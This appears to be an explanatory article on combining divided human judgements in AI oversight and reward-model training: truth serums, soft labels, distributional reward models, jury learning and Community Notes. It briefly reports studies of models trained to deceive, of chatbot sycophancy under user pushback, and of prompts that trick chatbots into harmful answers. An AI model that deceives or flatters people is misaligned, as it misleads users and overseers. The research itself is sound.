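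The last few judges receive a flat fee, because a judge near the end might otherwise mislead the final judge and profit from the mistake. Earlier judges have less influence because the final judge has seen enough independent information from others. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this arrangement if the judges are rational, share the same starting beliefs and receive evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed.

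The independence condition is hard to meet when everyone reads the same report. If most judges trust the same misleading table, the last judge will probably trust it too, and the market will pay the earlier judges for agreeing with the last one. The condition about shared beliefs can also fail. If the judges differ about how serious an omission is, the market will reward the earlier judges for guessing the last judge's values.

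### Trials with AI models

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction can detect deceptive AI models. A small "expert" model estimates how much one model's answer helps to predict another's, and these scores are used to rank the answers for training. With an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters, this training restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. Small models that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

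Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum against *sycophancy*, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its user. They sampled several responses from one model to the same true-or-false question, each with a prediction of the other responses, and used the resulting score as a training reward. The share of answers that changed when a user pushed back fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training didn't require known correct answers. The method encourages the model to report what it believes, but because all the responses come from that model, it can't correct a confident false belief. A simpler scheme without predictions worked about as well, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the extra reward for rare answers.

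The surprisingly popular rule has been less successful with AI models. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* compared it and several versions of the truth serum with majority voting on 871 code-review questions, each judged by four models. All these methods were about one percentage point less accurate than the majority vote, although the truth-serum versions gave better-calibrated confidence. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that in their mathematical model of AI panels, the rule on average separates right answers from wrong ones no better than majority voting. They think AI models have less of the bias that the rule corrects in human crowds. Another likely reason is that models trained on similar data make the same mistakes, so there is no informed minority for the rule to find. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*,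 found no consistent gain from polling AI models on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer.

None of these experiments paid people to judge AI output. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 payment schemes for people, does not yet recommend using them, because the evidence is weak and most of the schemes are too complicated to explain to the people paid. The surprisingly popular rule would be the easiest to try on an oversight panel, since it needs no special payments. Each judge would only have to predict, in addition to judging the summary, how many of the other six will approve it. If the developer had planted errors in some summaries, these predictions would show whether judges who notice an error know that their colleagues will miss it.

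## Training on the split itself

A developer can train on the split between judges instead of the majority label. If the judges vote 4–3 that a summary is accurate, the developer can record that four sevenths of them called it accurate, and train on that share. Majority labels treat a 4–3 vote the same as a 7–0 vote, although the 4–3 vote may mean that the question is ambiguous or that people's values differ.

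Such splits are common in the data used to train chatbots. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two collections of human comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, most disagreements involved unclear requests or matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be.

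### Hard and soft labels

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. Let d be the score for "accurate" minus the score for "not accurate". The model then predicts that a judge will say "accurate" with probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A hard label records only the majority's answer, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. This loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so training widens the gap without limit. The model assigns the majority's answer a probability of 73% at a gap of 1, 95% at 3, and 99.3% at 5.

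A soft label of 4/7 gives the loss

−(4/7) log p − (3/7) log(1 − p).

The slope of the loss with respect to d is p − 4/7, so the loss is lowest when p = 4/7. The gap then settles at log(4/3), or about 0.29. After a 6–1 vote it would settle at log 6, or about 1.79. Training on the seven verdicts as separate examples has the same effect, because their average loss has the same formula.

In practice, the gap learned from hard labels stops growing if the model can't tell similar cases apart, but it still ends up too large. Suppose 57% of a large pool of judges would approve each of a thousand similar summaries. Majority votes among seven judges from that pool would approve about 65% of the summaries, so training on those majority labels would produce a gap of 0.63, more than twice the correct one.

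### Mild agreement or two opposed groups

Suppose seven judges rate the summary from 1 to 5. The average is 3.29 whether five of them give it a 3 and two give it a 4, or four give it a 5 and three give it a 1. A reward model that learns one score per answer can't distinguish a summary that everyone finds passable from one that three judges reject completely.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trace this problem to *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a judge's verdict but is missing from the model's input, such as who the judge is. They prove that standard training on comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking ignores how much each judge cares. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and would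 rather not read about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

The same could happen with the summary. Suppose leaving out the risk to the plant's neighbours makes it 1 point better for each of four judges and 5 points worse for each of the other three. The total effect is −11 points, but when the judges compare versions, they prefer leaving the risk out by 4 to 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ratings can recover it, but they give more influence to people with extreme views, which the researchers warn could also be dangerous.

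Their alternative is a model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, answer a has a mean score μₐ and a standard deviation sₐ, and the probability that a judge prefers a to b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b)/√(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 4–3 vote only tells the model that the ratio in brackets is about 0.18. The means could be close together with little spread, or far apart with a lot. The model has to learn the spread from other comparisons. Against a poor summary that everyone rates 2, the passable summary would win 7–0, but the divisive one would still win only 4–3.

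To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed two sets of comparisons, one made for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. The share of variation that the model could explain from the text fell to 0.53, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for models trained on each set separately. The drop showed that something outside the text was affecting the verdicts.

A developer can use the predicted spread to score answers cautiously, by a low point in each answer's distribution instead of its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One of their distributional models did so 32% of the time when scoring by the average, but only 13% when scoring by the 1st percentile, with no change in its accuracy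 on harmless requests. The same switch lowered the rate for their other distributional model from 31% to 20%, but its accuracy fell by two percentage points.

The cautious rule would rank a summary that everyone rates 3 above the one with four 5s and three 1s. This protects a minority with serious objections, but it also gives a lot of power to a judge who dislikes all AI writing. It may also reward summaries so vague that nobody objects to them.

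### How reward models treat contested answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary reward models give contested pairs a smaller score gap. They used HelpSteer2, where annotators rate answers from 1 to 5. For a model trained on combined ratings, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better answer, 1.22 when they disagreed, 1.34 when they disagreed strongly, and 0.86 when most considered the pair tied. The model therefore scored contested pairs more like clear wins than like ties.

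They also measured how well each model could pick out the strongly contested pairs. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| One score, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
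| Distribution, method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Distribution, method of Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

Training on all labels didn't help the model find contested pairs, although it should work like training on soft labels. The calculation with log(4/3) assumes that the model can fit each case separately. A real reward model has to score new answers from their text, so it must also learn what divides people. Training on all labels also made the models less confident about the agreed pairs. Predicting distributions worked better, but the best model, a third type tested only on HelpSteer2, reached only 0.648. That is good enough to choose cases for human review, but too unreliable to decide which disagreements matter.

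The earlier experiment by Ali and colleagues gives more support for keeping the split, since training on every rating reduced toxicity more than training on majority ratings. But training on average ratings worked about as well, and an average doesn't record who disagreed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preserving how toxic each response seemed to people. Reducing the five-point scale to two points also weakened the effect, from −0.242 to −0.198.

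### Hidden agreement and false confidence

Judges sometimes appear divided only because they had to choose one answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark AI answers as acceptable or not. Each of the 107 prompts had three answers, which three people judged. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. For instance, a question about when Malaysia became independent could be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia itself was formed.

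The 79% mostly reflects how readily people accepted answers. They accepted 65% of answers overall, and if they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. Chua and colleagues suggest that some of the answers represent different cultural viewpoints, but the figure doesn't show this. Their method is still useful for a panel, because seven judges who split 4–3 over which of two summaries is better might all agree that both are good enough.

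Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared hard and soft labels on social media posts. Three people had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Models trained on either kind of label were right about 69% of the time overall, about 80% when annotators agreed and about 58% when they didn't. However, the researchers counted the majority label as correct, so these scores don't measure whether a model recognised that a post was contested.

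Soft labels did reduce false confidence. In 43% of the disputed test posts, annotators disagreed only about whether a post was hateful or offensive. When the models misclassified these posts, the hard-label model's average confidence was 71% and the soft-label model's was 65%. A third model, which learned each annotator's labels separately and averaged its predictions, had only 50% confidence in its errors but made more of them.

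### Predicting disagreement without a panel

Collecting seven verdicts on every case is expensive, so a developer might ask an AI model to predict how people would split. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chatbots with models trained to reason using problems with checkable answers.

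On the most divided cases, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Asking the ordinary chatbots to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself was probably not the problem. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models usually treated the labelling guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way.

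None of these methods predicted the split well. Averaged across model sizes, they missed the true share by 19 to 29 percentage points on the divided cases. Always guessing 50% on those cases would have missed by at most 17 points, although this requires knowing which cases are divided. A small model trained on thousands of human labels missed by 9 to 15 points on four of the five datasets. The chatbots were much weaker than today's, so newer ones may do better, but a developer should test their predictions against real panels before relying on them.

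### Choosing whose verdicts count

A soft label records how many judges disagree but not who they are. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text. Gordon and colleagues argue that a developer needs to know who disagrees, and why, before deciding how to handle the disagreement. Their method, jury learning, therefore lets the developer choose who sits on the simulated jury.

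Suppose a summary omits a small risk to the neighbours, and 80% of engineers but only 30% of local residents would call it accurate. A simulated jury of five engineers and two residents would approve the summary in about 85% of draws, while a jury of two engineers and five residents would approve it in about 36%. A 4–3 vote is one of these draws. The software reports the typical jury's verdict and how often other juries with the same composition would disagree with it. It can also find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict.

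The 18 moderators who tried the system gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and non-binary jurors 31.5 times. On a five-point toxicity scale, the system's predictions for the chosen jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model. The system is useful when people differ in values or taste. But it predicts verdicts from past labels, so a simulated juror can't find the table on page 212.

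### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes lets users of the social media platform X add context to misleading posts. X says everyone can see a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule, which requires agreement between people who have disagreed in the past.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method. The software predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

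μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful and iᵤ is the user's leniency. The software infers the user's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's, fₙ, from patterns in past ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, measures how much support the note gets beyond what viewpoint explains. X publishes the note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

Suppose two groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. All 90 raters from one group call a note helpful, and all ten from the other say it isn't. The note has 90% support, enough to pass an earlier version of the system that required 84%. But the formula fits these ratings with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.3, so X wouldn't publish it. A second note has 80% support in both groups. It would have failed the earlier rule, but now it passes with iₙ = 0.6. (This ignores the penalties that the software applies to extreme estimates.)

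Those penalties make it almost impossible to publish a note with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that they work like about nine extra ratings of zero. With k real ratings, the average support left after subtracting leniency and viewpoint must be at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k).

For seven ratings this is 0.91. A 4–3 vote averages only 0.57 before the subtraction, so the note stays unpublished while more ratings are collected. In the example above, even seven "helpful" ratings would be too few.

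In a survey experiment, users who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than users who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the old supermajority rule. This comparison used only 38 notes, but it suggests that agreement across viewpoints can be better evidence than a large majority.

The main drawback is that X publishes few notes. According to Laprevotte, it publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the post. About a third of the unpublished notes that passed the main model's other tests would also pass this one if they received enough further ratings like those they already had, but many never do. Columbia Journalism Review points out that the system fails on divisive topics because people with opposed views often don't agree that a post is misleading. One group can therefore block a true note.

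A panel's designer could use the same rule only if the judges had rated many of the same cases, because the software has to estimate their viewpoints from those ratings. The software also places everyone on a single scale. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one scale to avoid fitting noise in the data. If that scale mostly reflected party politics, the rule wouldn't require engineers and residents to agree.

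### Every rule is a choice about whose views count

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose such rules openly, with help from *social choice theory*, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. They give an example in which 23 voters rank three options:

| Ranking, best first | Voters |
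|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| C, A, B | 4 |
| C, B, A | 2 |

C wins under the Borda count. A wins if the voters eliminate the option with the fewest first-place votes and vote again. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Because these results form a cycle, the method drops the narrowest one (A over B), and B wins.

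In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, every method of combining rankings either lacks at least one attractive property or lets a single voter dictate the result. A developer who trains a standard reward model on these voters' comparisons has in effect chosen the Borda count, and the system will learn to produce C. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose both the voting rule and who gives feedback deliberately, and to justify those choices.

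The seven judges have only two options, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to their vote. The case for majority rule is strong because it treats all judges equally and favours neither answer. But the regulator may want to favour rejection, because a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection, or to give the neighbours more weight because they bear the risk. She can use voting theory to work out what each rule will do, but not to decide which of these aims is right.

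### When the split is only error

Soft labels are harder to justify when the question has a right answer. If page 212 proves that the summary is wrong, the correct label is zero, however many judges missed it. Even when nobody knows the answer, the vote share is usually the wrong target because it differs from the probability that the majority is right. If independent judges are each right 80% of the time and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a 5–2 majority is 98% likely to be right, although its vote share is only 71%. On factual questions, a developer who can estimate the judges' accuracy should train on the probability that the majority is right.

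Small panels also give very rough estimates of how divided people are. After a 4–3 vote, the share of a larger population that would approve could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Three judges give an even rougher estimate. If 80% of people agreed about every post, three annotators would still disagree on about 48% of posts. In the hate-speech data they disagreed on 49%, so this figure alone doesn't show that the posts were deeply controversial. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three annotators are too few to distinguish a real difference in standards from a misreading. They have some evidence against carelessness, since annotators who chose different labels often highlighted the same words.

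This noise matters less for training than it seems to, because shares that are too high in some cases and too low in others cancel out across many similar cases, so the model can still learn the correct average. Errors in majority labels don't cancel out this way, as the thousand summaries showed. A developer who wants to know whether a particular case is divisive still needs more judges.

The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, can erase the split because it favours whichever answer scores higher, even if the gap is only 0.29. Developers usually limit this by penalising the system for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, a score gap of d multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by e^(d/β). With β = 0.1, a system that started with even odds would call the summary accurate about 95% of the time, although only 57% of the judges did.

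A developer can avoid this by giving the system a better option than "accurate" or "not accurate". For a contested question, Conitzer and colleagues suggest presenting several answers that together represent people's views. The system could tell the regulator that every statement in the summary is true but that it omits a risk some judges consider important. The developer would have to check that training rewards this kind of answer. Among the divisive prompts in one benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six unclear requests where a chatbot had asked the user what they meant, and the AI judge marked the chatbot down in five of them.
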